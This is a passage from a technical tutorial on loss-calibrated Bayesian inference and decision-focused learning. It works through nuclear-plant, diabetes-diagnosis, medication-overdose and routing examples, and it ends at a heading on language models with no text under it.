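A decision threshold is the natural first choice when the system makes an explicit decision and its probabilities are reasonably accurate. Elkan (2001) recommended training on the data as they are, then computing the best decision from the estimated probabilities. This keeps the full effective sample size, and a hospital and a pharmacy that assign different costs to a missed overdose can use the same model with different thresholds.

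A threshold can't help if the model gives an overdose question the same probability as thousands of routine ones. This can happen because training stopped before the model learned the rare case, or because the model is too small to learn everything. Weights help in both situations, since the model learns heavily weighted rare cases sooner, and a small model's errors shift toward examples with lower weights. Weights are also more practical when the output is free text, because an assistant that writes a paragraph about a medicine has no single probability to compare with 1/1001 unless a separate classifier checks the question or the answer.

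Using both training weights and a decision threshold makes sense when the rare case needs extra weight during training but full cost weights would leave too few effective examples. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simplified model, weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency are enough for the model to learn common and rare classes equally quickly, and they report that practitioners had already settled on the same exponent. For the medication data this means a weight of about 32 instead of 1,000, which keeps an effective sample of about 52,500. The system should then divide the odds in the model's output by 32 before it applies the threshold of 1/1001. Equivalently, it can send a patient to emergency help whenever the raw output exceeds 3.1%. This conversion is exact only if training produced the output that minimises the weighted loss, so the designers need to check the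 converted probabilities on unweighted held-out data.

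## Loss-calibrated inference: choosing an approximation for the decision it serves

Even a well-chosen decision threshold can lead to bad decisions if the system compares it with an inaccurate probability. Bayesian methods derive that probability from a posterior, which cannot be computed exactly for most realistic models. Engineers substitute a simpler distribution, usually the one that resembles the posterior most closely overall. In 2011, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues argued that engineers should instead choose the one that leads to the best decision. The argument is sound, but the algorithm built on it has improved results only slightly in tests, and better general-purpose approximations have improved them far more.

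### How an approximation can reverse a decision

Let θ be the unknown quantity, p(θ) its exact posterior, and L(θ, h) the cost of taking action h when the truth is θ. The best action has the lowest expected cost:

$$R_p(h)=\int L(\theta,h)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The exact posterior serves every decision, whatever the costs, but any approximation q is wrong somewhere, and the costs determine where being wrong matters.

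Lacoste-Julien and colleagues illustrate this with the operator of a nuclear plant, who is uncertain of its temperature and must either keep it running or shut it down. They give no figures, so suppose that a meltdown has a loss of 1,000, a shutdown has a loss of 20 whatever the temperature, and running safely has no loss. The posterior has two peaks. The main one, centred on 300 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, holds 95.1% of the probability, and a small one, centred on 340 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, holds the other 4.9%. The plant melts down above 331 degrees, and the probability of that is 5%, nearly all of it from the small peak. Running therefore has an expected loss of 50, against 20 for shutting down, so the operator should shut down. The break-even probability of a meltdown is 20/1,000, or 2%.

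Now suppose that the software can only represent the temperature by a single Gaussian, or bell curve. The usual method, variational inference, picks the Gaussian with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(\theta)\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

The divergence is an average under q, so a region that q leaves out adds almost nothing to it. If q reproduces one isolated peak that holds a share w of the probability, then q equals p/w on that peak, and the divergence is −log w. This is about 0.05 for the main peak and 3.0 for the small one, so minimising the divergence places q on the main peak. Spreading q over both would put probability on the temperatures between them, where p is low and q/p is therefore large. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls this behaviour zero-forcing, because q has to be close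 to zero wherever p is. Under the resulting Gaussian, the probability of overheating is about 0.1%, so the operator calculates an expected cost of 1 for running the plant and leaves it on.

The reversed divergence, KL(p‖q), averages over p, so the fit must now account for the small peak. Minka shows that the Gaussian minimising this divergence has the same mean and variance as p. Here the mean is 302 degrees and the standard deviation is 13, so the estimated chance of overheating is 1.3%. The plant still stays on. The small peak widens the bell curve, but the curve is symmetrical, so much of the extra width covers harmlessly low temperatures.

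### Excess risk

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues measure an approximation by the extra cost of acting on it. Let $h_q$ be the best action if q were true and $h_p$ the best action under the exact posterior. Then

$$d_L(p\,\|\,q)=R_p(h_q)-R_p(h_p)$$

Both terms use the exact posterior, because what the software represents doesn't affect whether the plant melts down. For the first two Gaussians, the excess risk is 50 − 20 = 30.

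| Distribution | Chance of overheating | Apparent cost of running | Decision | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 5% | 50 | Shut down | 0 |
| Gaussian with smallest KL(q‖p) | 0.1% | 1 | Keep running | 30 |
| Gaussian with matching mean and variance | 1.3% | 13 | Keep running | 30 |
| Gaussian, mean 302, standard deviation 15 | 2.7% | 27 | Shut down | 0 |

The last Gaussian fits the posterior less well than the one above it but leads to the right decision. A Gaussian centred on 1,000 degrees also leads to the right decision. With two actions, $d_L$ only separates approximations that lead to the right action from those that don't, so an algorithm can't use it to improve an approximation gradually. Evaluating $d_L$ also requires the exact posterior, which is unavailable. The measure is more informative when one approximation is used for many inputs, because each input requires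 its own decision.

The KL divergence is itself a special case of excess risk. Suppose that the "action" is to publish a probability density h for θ, and that the cost is −log h(θ), which is large if the truth turns out to be something h called improbable. Under q, the best density to publish is q itself. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$d_L(p\,\|\,q)=-\int p\log q\,d\theta+\int p\log p\,d\theta=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

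Minimising KL(p‖q) is therefore the right choice when the task is to report the whole distribution. Variational inference minimises KL(q‖p) instead, so it lacks even this justification.

How closely must q match p for the decision to be safe? Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, answers this by calculating the smallest KL change that can alter the best action. To reverse the plant decision, q has to lower the chance of overheating from 5% to 2%, and the smallest KL(q‖p) that can do so is

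$$0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.05}+0.98\log\frac{0.98}{0.95}\approx 0.012$$

Any approximation closer than this is certain to give the right decision, but the best single Gaussian is four times as far away. If a shutdown cost 500 instead of 20, the threshold would be 50%, and any approximation within a divergence of 0.83 would be certain to give the right decision. So a fit that is close enough when the two costs are similar can be far too loose when one is much larger than the other.

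Even without unequal losses, the approximation with the lower KL divergence can be worse for the task. Plummer compares approximations to a four-variable Gaussian in which two pairs of variables have correlations of 0.70 and 0.35. An approximation that keeps only the stronger correlation has a KL divergence of 0.07, against 0.62 for one that keeps only the weaker. But when the task is to estimate a quantity that depends on the weakly correlated pair, the first approximation has an excess risk of 0.12 and the second has none. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues find a similar mismatch in regression with squared error. Both the excess risk and the KL divergence penalise errors in the estimated mean, but the excess risk weights them by where future inputs will fall.

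### Deriving loss-EM

Since nobody can minimise $d_L$ directly, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues turn to a bound. They first convert costs to utilities, U(θ, h) = M − L(θ, h), where M is a constant above the largest possible cost, so that every utility is positive. Minimising expected cost is then the same as maximising the logarithm of expected utility. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives an average under q, and Jensen's inequality states that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

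$$\log\int p\,U\,d\theta=\log\int q\,\frac{p\,U}{q}\,d\theta\;\ge\;\int q\log\frac{p\,U}{q}\,d\theta=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\int q\log U\,d\theta$$

The first term on the right rewards a close fit to the posterior, and the second rewards an approximation under which the action looks good. The algorithm, loss-EM, raises this bound by alternating two steps, in the manner of the older expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

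1. Keep the action h fixed and choose q to maximise the bound. This fits q to a reweighted posterior, proportional to p(θ)U(θ, h).
2. Keep q fixed and choose the action that maximises the average of log U under q.

The steps repeat until the action stops changing. A simpler version uses the approximation log(M − L) ≈ log M − L/M, which is accurate when M is much larger than the costs. The first step then minimises

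$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\frac{1}{M}R_q(h)$$

and the second chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under q. As M grows, the cost term shrinks to nothing and only ordinary variational inference remains. M has no effect on which action is truly best, since adding a constant to every utility leaves their order unchanged, but it controls how strongly the costs affect the approximation.

That is awkward for rare disasters, because the largest loss determines M. If a few extreme losses make M far larger than the typical loss, calibration effectively disappears, as Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) point out in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*. They suggest setting M near, for example, the 90th percentile of the losses seen after an ordinary first fit. This is possible in the simplified version, although the bound may no longer hold. Their other suggestion,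 a utility of $e^{-\gamma L}$, keeps every utility positive but flattens extreme losses. If γ is 1/20 in the plant example, a shutdown has a utility of 0.37 and running has an expected utility of 0.95, so even the exact posterior would favour running. They report consistent gains on regression and recommendation problems, which the method suits better than it suits rare disasters such as meltdowns.

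### Loss-EM on the power plant

Loss-EM still makes the wrong decision in this example, whichever action it starts from. Suppose the current action is to keep running, in the simplified version with M = 1,000. The cost term is then 1,000 times q's chance of overheating, divided by 1,000, which is simply that chance. Minimising it makes q give overheating even less probability, so the second step chooses to keep running. If the algorithm starts from a shutdown instead, the cost term is the same for every q, so the first step is ordinary variational inference. It returns the Gaussian with a 0.1% chance of overheating, and the second step chooses to run the plant.

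A better starting point therefore wouldn't help, and neither would comparing the bounds for the two actions. With M = 1,001, shutting down has the higher true log expected utility (6.89, against 6.86 for running), but running has the higher bound when each is the best a Gaussian can reach (about 6.85, against 6.84 for shutting down). The bound is tighter for running because the utility of running is tiny in the danger zone. Multiplying the posterior by that utility nearly removes the small peak, leaving a shape that a Gaussian fits well. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues note the same tendency in the gradient of their classifier, where the loss term pushes towards the previous decision.

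Weighting the posterior by cost instead of utility reverses this. *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2019) analyses a version that bounds the log expected cost of each action from below and picks the action with the lowest bound. Costs must be positive, so we set the cost of running safely to 1. The best Gaussian for running the plant now sits on the small peak. The bounds are about 3.9 for running and 2.9 for shutting down, so the method correctly chooses to shut down. The method won't always choose correctly, because a loose lower bound can make a dangerous action's expected cost seem low.

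Jaiswal and colleagues also prove that calibration matters less as data accumulate. The cost factor doesn't depend on the data, so it acts like a change to the prior (the distribution assumed before seeing any data), and enough observations outweigh it. Under their conditions, calibrated and ordinary variational decisions both approach the best decision for the true parameter. One condition is that costs vary continuously with the parameter, which fails here because the cost jumps at the meltdown point. The intuition still applies, because enough thermometer readings would eliminate one of the two peaks, and a single Gaussian would then be adequate.

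### The Gaussian-process experiment

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested loss-EM on two-class problems with a Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution over functions. They generated 100 synthetic datasets, each with 15 training points between 0 and 1. The loss for a false negative was always 1, while the loss for a false positive took five values from 1 to 0.05. They drew the 1,000 test inputs from the training range, a slightly shifted range (0.2 to 1.2) or a strongly shifted range (0.5 to 1.5), and repeated everything ten times.

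The experiment compared three approximations. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at the posterior's highest point and sets its width from the curvature there. Loss-EM's first step applied the same technique to the reweighted posterior. Expectation propagation, which aims to minimise KL(p‖q), used the costs only in the final decision. The scores below are excess risks for test inputs in the training range, scaled so that the best possible decision rule scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

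| Cost of a false positive | Laplace | Loss-EM | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.63 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| 0.38 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.19 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

Calibration made no difference here when the two kinds of error carried equal losses, and it reduced the excess risk by 12% to 15% when the losses were moderately unequal. The Laplace approximation did worst at the most extreme setting, where a false negative carried twenty times the loss of a false positive. Calibration barely helped there, while expectation propagation reduced the excess risk more than fiftyfold. Across all fifteen combinations of losses and test ranges, loss-EM did better than Laplace in nine, the same in two and worse in four. Expectation propagation did better than loss-EM in all fifteen.

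It makes sense that a better approximation would win, because a q that matched p exactly would need no calibration and would work for any costs. Loss-EM had to run separately for each cost setting and each test set, and it still relied on a Laplace approximation that handled the tails badly. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed the obvious response, which was to calibrate the stronger method.

### Calibrating expectation propagation

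Morais and Pillow (2022) did this eleven years later in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*. A posterior is a product of the prior and one factor for each data point. Expectation propagation replaces each of these factors with a simple Gaussian and improves the Gaussians in turn. To improve one, it removes that Gaussian from the product, multiplies in the true factor, finds the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the result, and divides out the other factors to get the replacement.

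Loss-calibrated expectation propagation adds a factor for the utility of the chosen action and approximates it as it does the others. Before each update of this factor, the algorithm chooses the best action under the approximation with that factor removed. The utility factor stays in place while the algorithm updates the data factors, so the utility influences the whole fit.

In Morais and Pillow's version of the reactor problem, the posterior again has a small peak in the danger zone. Ordinary variational inference, loss-calibrated variational inference and ordinary expectation propagation led to the decision to leave the reactor on. Only the new method led to a shutdown, and its Gaussian approximation looks like a poor fit to the posterior. This is the clearest success for calibration in this line of work, but it is a single example constructed to show the effect.

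They then repeated the 2011 classification test with twenty simulated datasets per setting and found the same pattern as before. With equal costs and test inputs from the training range, the excess risk was about 0.05 for both variational methods and 0.00006 for both kinds of expectation propagation. Calibration sometimes helped expectation propagation a little at moderate cost ratios. At the twenty-to-one ratio, calibrated expectation propagation had a higher average excess risk than the ordinary version in all three test ranges, for instance 0.0018 against 0.0014 in the training range. No difference between a calibrated method and its ordinary version was statistically significant.

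The two results are compatible. In this kind of classification the posterior has a single peak, and a well-chosen Gaussian can follow it closely enough that few decisions go wrong. The reactor's posterior has two peaks, and no single Gaussian can represent both. Even there, a mixture of two Gaussians, where feasible, is better than a single calibrated one because it also gives a realistic estimate of the danger. Calibration is worth trying when a richer approximation isn't feasible, but its result needs checking against the exact posterior on at least a few cases, for example with a slow sampling method.

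Another option is to keep the approximation and correct the decision. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019), Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami train a separate model to choose decisions from the approximate posterior. This approach works with any inference method. But a correction learned from observed outcomes depends on the data containing the relevant mistakes, and a nuclear plant operator will have little data on meltdowns.

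### Sampling where the actions differ

Many systems draw random samples from the posterior instead of fitting a distribution to it, then average the loss of each action over the samples. This Monte Carlo estimate isn't biased against small peaks, but a small sample can miss them by chance. With 21 draws from the plant's posterior, there is a 34% chance that none lands in the danger zone, in which case the operator keeps the plant running.

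Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner (2015), in *Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection*, work out where to sample instead. They first bound the expected excess cost by the probability of choosing a wrong action, multiplied by the gap between the best and worst actions. They then bound that probability by an expression that depends on the sampling scheme only through the variance of the estimated differences in utility. The distribution that minimises the total variance is

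$$q^*(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\sqrt{\sum_{a}\sum_{a'\neq a}\big(u(\theta,a)-u(\theta,a')\big)^2}$$

where u(θ, a) is the utility of action a. Samples should come from situations that are both probable and consequential for the choice. A situation that is terrible whatever the operator does gets no extra samples, because it can't affect the decision.

In the plant example, the two actions differ in utility by 20 at safe temperatures and by 980 in the danger zone. About 72% of the draws from q\* therefore fall in the danger zone, compared with 5% from p. To keep the estimate unbiased, the algorithm multiplies each draw's utility by p/q\*, the same kind of correction weight used in training. With 21 independent draws, the probability of the wrong decision falls from 34% to about 1.5%.

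Because of the correction weight, loss-calibrated sampling has the same target as plain sampling and, with enough draws, gives the same decision, but it needs fewer draws to reach it. Loss-EM changes what the approximation is fitted to, and can end up with the wrong answer however long it runs.

Abbasnejad and colleagues tested the method on plant-control problems with up to 100 temperature variables. With all 100, 200 samples from the ordinary distribution never identified the best action, while 200 from q\* sometimes did. They also simulated a robot unsure which end of a room it was in, with a charger and a staircase nearby, and q\* again needed far fewer samples. But the robot's utilities were 400 for reaching the charger, 1 for falling down the stairs and 10 for anything else, so the samples went mainly to the charger. The robot test therefore shows that the method finds large rewards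 quickly, but is weaker evidence that it helps avoid falls.

Sampling from q\* is also harder than the theory assumes. The theory treats draws as independent, but the algorithm usually has to use a Markov chain, which moves between nearby points and can take a long time to cross from one peak to another. If the chain never reaches the small peak, that peak's high priority has no effect.

A compromise that takes less computation is to draw from a variational approximation and then reweight the draws, as *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) does when it estimates the risk of later decisions. This removes much of the approximation's bias where the approximation and the posterior overlap well. For the plant, the variational Gaussian puts 0.1% of its draws in the danger zone instead of 5%, so those draws need an average weight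 of about 50. Even with 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that none lands in the danger zone, in which case the estimate omits the danger however the draws are weighted.

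## Loss-calibrated training of neural networks

A neural network can have millions of parameters, so engineers can only approximate its posterior, often crudely. Taking the costs of errors into account when fitting the approximation should therefore help more than it does in small models. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, adapted loss-EM to neural networks by adding one term to the usual training loss. Their networks made better decisions, but on their largest problem most of the gain came from applying the costs to the final decision, which is possible with any network that outputs probabilities.

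### The utility term

Let $x_i$ be a training input, $y_i$ its label and $h_i$ the decision the network currently favours for it. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat\theta_i)\;+\;\lVert\theta\rVert^2\;-\;\sum_i\log\sum_{c}u(h_i,c)\,p(c\mid x_i,\hat\theta_i)$$

The first sum is the ordinary cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the recorded labels a high probability. The middle term penalises large parameters and acts as the prior. Together they are the standard loss for a network with dropout. In the Bayesian reading of dropout, each random pattern of switched-off units is one draw from an approximate posterior. The parameters left active in the draw for example i are written $\hat\theta_i$.

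The last sum is new. For each possible truth c, it multiplies the utility of the decision by the probability the network gives to c, and these products add up to the decision's expected utility. As in loss-EM, the utilities must not be negative. The sum doesn't contain the label, so it measures how good the decision is according to the network's own probabilities, whether or not the decision is right.

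Training alternates between decisions and parameters:

1. Run the network several times on each input in a batch, with a different dropout pattern each time. Average the utility of every possible decision over these runs and set $h_i$ to the best one.
2. Hold the decisions fixed, draw new dropout patterns and take one gradient step on the whole objective.

Loss-EM fits the approximation fully before updating the decisions. Cobb and colleagues update them after every gradient step, which makes the method practical for larger networks.

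### A worked diagnosis

Cobb and colleagues illustrate the method with a doctor who must decide whether a patient is healthy or has moderate or severe diabetes. They give each mistake a cost, up to £100 for telling a severely ill patient that they are healthy, and calculate its utility by dividing the cost by 50 and subtracting the result from 2.

| Diagnosis given | Truly healthy | Truly moderate | Truly severe |
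|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Moderate | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Severe | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Suppose the network gives a patient a 50% chance of being healthy, 20% of moderate diabetes and 30% of severe diabetes. The expected utilities are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{healthy:}\quad & 0.5(2.0)+0.2(1.0)+0.3(0.0)=1.20\\
\text{moderate:}\quad & 0.5(1.2)+0.2(2.0)+0.3(1.3)=1.39\\
\text{severe:}\quad & 0.5(1.1)+0.2(1.4)+0.3(2.0)=1.43
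\end{aligned}$$

The best diagnosis is "severe", although the patient is most likely healthy. This calculation requires only the probabilities and the table, so it also works with a network trained in the ordinary way.

The utility term also changes the predicted probabilities. If 50%, 20% and 30% of a large group of patients with identical test results are healthy, moderately ill and severely ill, ordinary cross-entropy would lead a flexible network to predict exactly these figures. With the decision set to "severe", minimising the label and utility terms together leads it to predict 39%, 18% and 43% instead. The network overstates the risk of severe illness, so its output is not a reliable estimate of frequency.

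Like loss-EM in the power-plant example, the term can also entrench a worse decision. If the network initially favours "moderate", the same calculation gives probabilities of 42%, 31% and 27%. The expected utility is then 1.48 for "moderate" and 1.43 for "severe", so the next round keeps "moderate", at an avoidable cost of £2 per patient. If an untrained network gives each condition a probability of one third, both diagnoses have an expected utility of 1.50, so the network's random starting values could determine the outcome of training.

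For the medication assistant, this tendency works against caution. Let the utility be 1,000 minus the cost, and let p be the network's probability of an overdose. While p is low enough for the assistant to answer normally, the utility term is −log(1 − p) plus a constant, which is the same as adding a second copy of the question labelled "routine". When p is high enough for it to choose emergency help, the possible utilities are 999 and 1,000, so the term hardly depends on p. A flexible network that starts by answering normally would therefore learn half the true probability. It could keep answering questions that it should refer because their true overdose probability is 0.1% to 0.2%. This error is in the dangerous direction, although the avoidable cost is at most about 1 unit per question.

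### Corrupted labels

In a first test, Cobb and colleagues simulated blood-test results for the diabetes problem, with some wrong diagnoses among the 150 training patients. They compared three small networks: one with the ordinary loss, one with double weight on the two illnesses, and one with the utility term. All three used the utility table for their final diagnoses and avoided diagnosing ill patients as healthy. But the ordinary and weighted networks often classified healthy patients as moderately ill. The network with the utility term had the highest average utility, and the weighted network had the lowest.

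The comparison was unfair to the weighted network because the costs were applied twice, once in its training weights and again in the utility table. The utilities are also applied twice with the calibrated network, but the resulting distortion depends on which decision the network currently favours.

Cobb and colleagues then trained networks on 2,500 handwritten digits and gave special importance to 3 and 8. A correct answer had a utility of 1, a wrong answer of "3" or "8" had 0.3, and any other mistake had 0. With accurate labels, the unweighted, weighted and loss-calibrated networks reached similar utility on the test images, even when they were too small to learn every digit well. When half the training labels were random, the calibrated network did best and the weighted network did worse than the unweighted one. The gaps closed as the share of random labels fell.

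Class weights do badly here because they depend on the recorded label. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about 45% of the images labelled 3 show something else. Giving that label more weight amplifies the wrong examples as much as the right ones, and with only about 250 images under each label, a network can memorise many of them. In Cobb and colleagues' probabilistic explanation, the cross-entropy encodes an assumption about how labels arise, including how often they are wrong, and weighting it changes that assumption. A utility describes the consequences of a decision and should not change beliefs about the labels.

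But the calibrated network's advantage may have little to do with stakes. For every decision except "3" and "8", the utility term in this experiment is exactly −log p(h | x), the cross-entropy the network would have if its own decision were the label. Suppose an image of a 7 is mislabelled as 2, but the network's decision is still 7. The label term trains the network towards 2 while the utility term trains it towards 7, which makes the wrong label harder to memorise. A utility of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any mistake would have the same effect without favouring any digit. Cobb and colleagues didn't include that control, so we can't tell whether the network benefited from the utilities or from training partly on its own answers.

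### Street scenes

The largest test used CamVid, a set of images filmed from a moving car, in which a network must assign every pixel to a class such as road, sky or pedestrian. The network had about 5.5 million parameters and was trained on 367 images. Correct labels had a utility of 0.8. Wrongly labelling a pixel as car, pedestrian or cyclist had a utility of 0.4, wrongly labelling it as sky or building had 0, and other mistakes had 0.2. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist counted as correct.

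Cobb and colleagues scored each network twice, once using the most likely class as its answer and once using the class with the highest expected utility. They measured overlap for the second kind of answer by dividing the area that the predicted and true regions share by the area that at least one of them covers.

| Training | Utility, likeliest class | Utility, best expected utility | Pedestrian overlap | Car overlap |
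|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.619 | 0.676 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Class weights | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

Using the utilities to make decisions raised the ordinary network's score by 0.057, and calibrated training added another 0.009. About 86% of the total improvement came from a change that needs no retraining. Calibrated training adds 0.033 when the networks report the most likely class, but 0.009 is the better measure of its value because anyone who has written down the utilities can also use them to make decisions with almost no extra work. The score with class weights was within 0.003 of the calibrated network's, and the results have no error bars.

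The overlap scores are stronger evidence for calibrated training. Pedestrians take up few pixels, so an improvement on them barely changes average utility, just as a rare example barely affects ordinary training. Calibrated training doubled the pedestrian overlap while the scores for road, pavement and trees stayed almost the same, but the resulting 0.13 is still far too low to rely on in a car. Applying the utilities to the decision also reduced accuracy less for the calibrated network (from 82.5% to 81.8%) than for the ordinary one (from 81.1% to 78.1%).

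The errors in these experiments also differed only mildly in severity. Overlooking a pedestrian lost at most twice as much utility as detecting one that wasn't there, and the ratio for the digits was about 1.4 to 1. The experiments therefore give little guidance for a ratio of a thousand to one.

### Continuous decisions

The sum over c works only when the possible truths form a short list. A doctor choosing a dose, or a shop choosing how much to order, faces a continuous range of outcomes and decisions. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues replace the sum with two layers of random sampling. They draw parameters from the approximate posterior, draw outcomes from the model with those parameters, and average the utility. They write each draw as a smooth function of fixed random noise, so gradients can pass through the sampling. The algorithm can then adjust the decisions and the approximate posterior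 together by gradient steps. For some losses, including squared and absolute error, it can calculate the best decision directly.

They also showed that adding a constant to every utility weakens the utility term, as raising M does in loss-EM. If every entry in the diabetes table were 10 higher, the term would push the example patient's probabilities about one-eighth as strongly. Calibration is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero, and multiplying all utilities by the same number then has no effect.

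The improvements were consistent but small. On a standard statistical example that estimates a treatment's effect in eight schools, with overestimates penalised four times as heavily as underestimates, calibration reduced the average loss by about 1%. On a music data set with 1,000 listeners and 100 artists, the reduction was 1% to 4%, depending on the loss function. Ordinary variational inference ran about ten times faster on the music data, so a designer could use the time saved for a more flexible approximation instead.

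### Correction after training

Calibrated training, like loss-EM, has to start again whenever the costs change. A hospital's network would then give patients different probabilities without any new evidence about them. For these reasons, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, left the posterior alone and trained a second network to correct its predictions. With p(y) as the original prediction for an input, q(y) as the corrected one and M as the largest possible cost, the second network minimises, summed over a set of inputs,

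$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[L(h,y)\big]$$

This is the simplified loss-EM objective, applied to the predicted outcome instead of the parameters. The method needs no labels for the inputs and works with any posterior approximation. At decision time, the corrected network needs one forward pass, whereas sampling methods need one per sample.

The objective has the same bias towards the current decision. For a fixed decision, the best correction multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{-L(h,y)/M}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This divides the odds of an overdose by 2.7 if the medication assistant currently answers normally, but hardly changes them if it currently refers the patient. In a two-way choice like this, a separate correction for each input would never change the original decision. Any improvement must come from the second network itself,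 perhaps because fitting many inputs at once smooths out errors.

Vadera and colleagues first tested the correction on a two-class problem in which a missed positive had a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.1. It lowered the average loss for three kinds of approximate posterior, from 0.019 to 0.016, from 0.018 to 0.017 and from 0.021 to 0.018. For two of the three, the average improvement was smaller than its standard deviation across the ten repetitions.

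The correction worked better in larger tests. On randomly rotated CIFAR-10 photographs, where the network could refer an image to an expert for a fee, the corrected network had lower losses than both its uncorrected version and a calibrated sampling method, whatever the fee. With 30% to 70% of labels at risk of corruption, the correction helped most at moderate levels, and every method did badly at the highest levels.

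On street scenes, the correction had better overlap scores for cars, pedestrians and cyclists than class weights or Cobb and colleagues' method, but the comparison gave it an advantage. Its posterior sampling started from a network trained with class weights, and the second network then trained for 15,000 steps. The tested version of Cobb and colleagues' method started from an ordinary network and had 1,000 steps of calibrated training.

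### Decision-focused learning

Researchers in logistics and planning developed a similar method called decision-focused learning. Their systems often predict many quantities, such as travel times, and pass them to a program that finds the best plan. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor to make predictions that lead to good plans. It compares each plan with what actually happened, so unlike the utility term, it can penalise the model for a wrong decision.

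Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, give the example of three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. Predicting 60 minutes for the slowest route does no harm, because nobody would take it anyway. Predicting 13 minutes for the fastest sends the driver down the 12-minute route. Squared error penalises the harmless mistake a hundred times as heavily. If t is the list of true times, $\hat t$ the list of predictions and w\*(t) the best route for times t, the regret is

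$$t^\top w^*(\hat t)-t^\top w^*(t)$$

or 2 minutes in this case. For the medication assistant's two-way choice, the regret is just the entry in the cost matrix, so minimising it amounts to the cost-weighted classification described earlier.

Like excess risk, regret usually stays the same when a prediction changes slightly, so gradient descent can't use it directly. Many systems therefore minimise a substitute called SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret:

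$$-t^\top w^*(t)+2\hat t^\top w^*(t)-(2\hat t-t)^\top w^*(2\hat t-t)$$

It exaggerates the prediction error by doubling each prediction and subtracting the true value. In the example, this gives 16, 12 and 30 minutes, so the loss is −10 + 26 − 12 = 4. Its gradient lowers the prediction for the fastest route and raises the prediction for the one the driver took by mistake. If the model had predicted 11.5 minutes for the fastest route, the driver would have chosen correctly, but the loss would still be 1 because the margin was narrow.

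Liu (2026) says in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that training on decisions can work better than training for accurate prediction when the model cannot represent the true pattern, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. Training on decisions can make the line fit well near the point where the decision changes, even if it fits badly elsewhere. If the model can represent the true pattern, it may learn more slowly when trained on decisions, because this training discards information that training for accurate prediction would use.

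Training on decisions is also less stable. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, attribute this to a loss surface with flat stretches and sharp drops. They mix in the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss, whose influence declines during training, and report lower regret and steadier progress. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) derives the regret gradient from the squared-error gradient by filtering out errors that don't affect the decision, which is one reason the two gradients can work together. *DFF* (2025) warns that limited data can bias decision-focused models, and starts from an existing predictor rather than training from scratch.

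Average regret can be the wrong target when the concern is rare disasters. Mandi and colleagues built routing and packing problems in which some options were attractive on average but occasionally very bad. Certain roads cost a tenth of the usual amount 80% of the time and three times the usual amount otherwise. The table gives the average regret over the worst tenth of test cases.

| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | Reweighted SPO+ |
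|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, ordinary data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Routing, rare disruptions | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Packing, ordinary data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Packing, rare disruptions | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

On ordinary data, training on decisions improved the worst cases. With rare disruptions, it roughly doubled their regret compared with squared error, because the model learned to use the options that were better on average. Mandi and colleagues' remedy multiplies the gradient of each example by

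$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell_i/\eta-1)}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is its SPO+ loss, η is the 90th percentile of the losses in the batch and β sets how sharp the cut-off is. With β = 50, the value they selected for routing with disruptions, an example with a loss 10% above η has a weight of 0.99 and one 10% below has a weight of 0.01. The model therefore trains almost entirely on the worst tenth of each batch. This changes the objective from average regret to regret in the worst cases. It clearly helped in the packing problem, but in routing its advantage over squared error was smaller than the variation between runs.

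Regret also differs from harm. In another of Mandi and colleagues' examples, one route always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 on the tenth. Minimising the worst regret favours the variable route, because the steady one is 25 minutes slower on the rare good day, but minimising the worst travel time favours the steady route. Regret counts a missed opportunity the same as an injury of equal size, so a designer who wants to prevent disasters usually needs to measure the worst outcomes.

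### Use with language models

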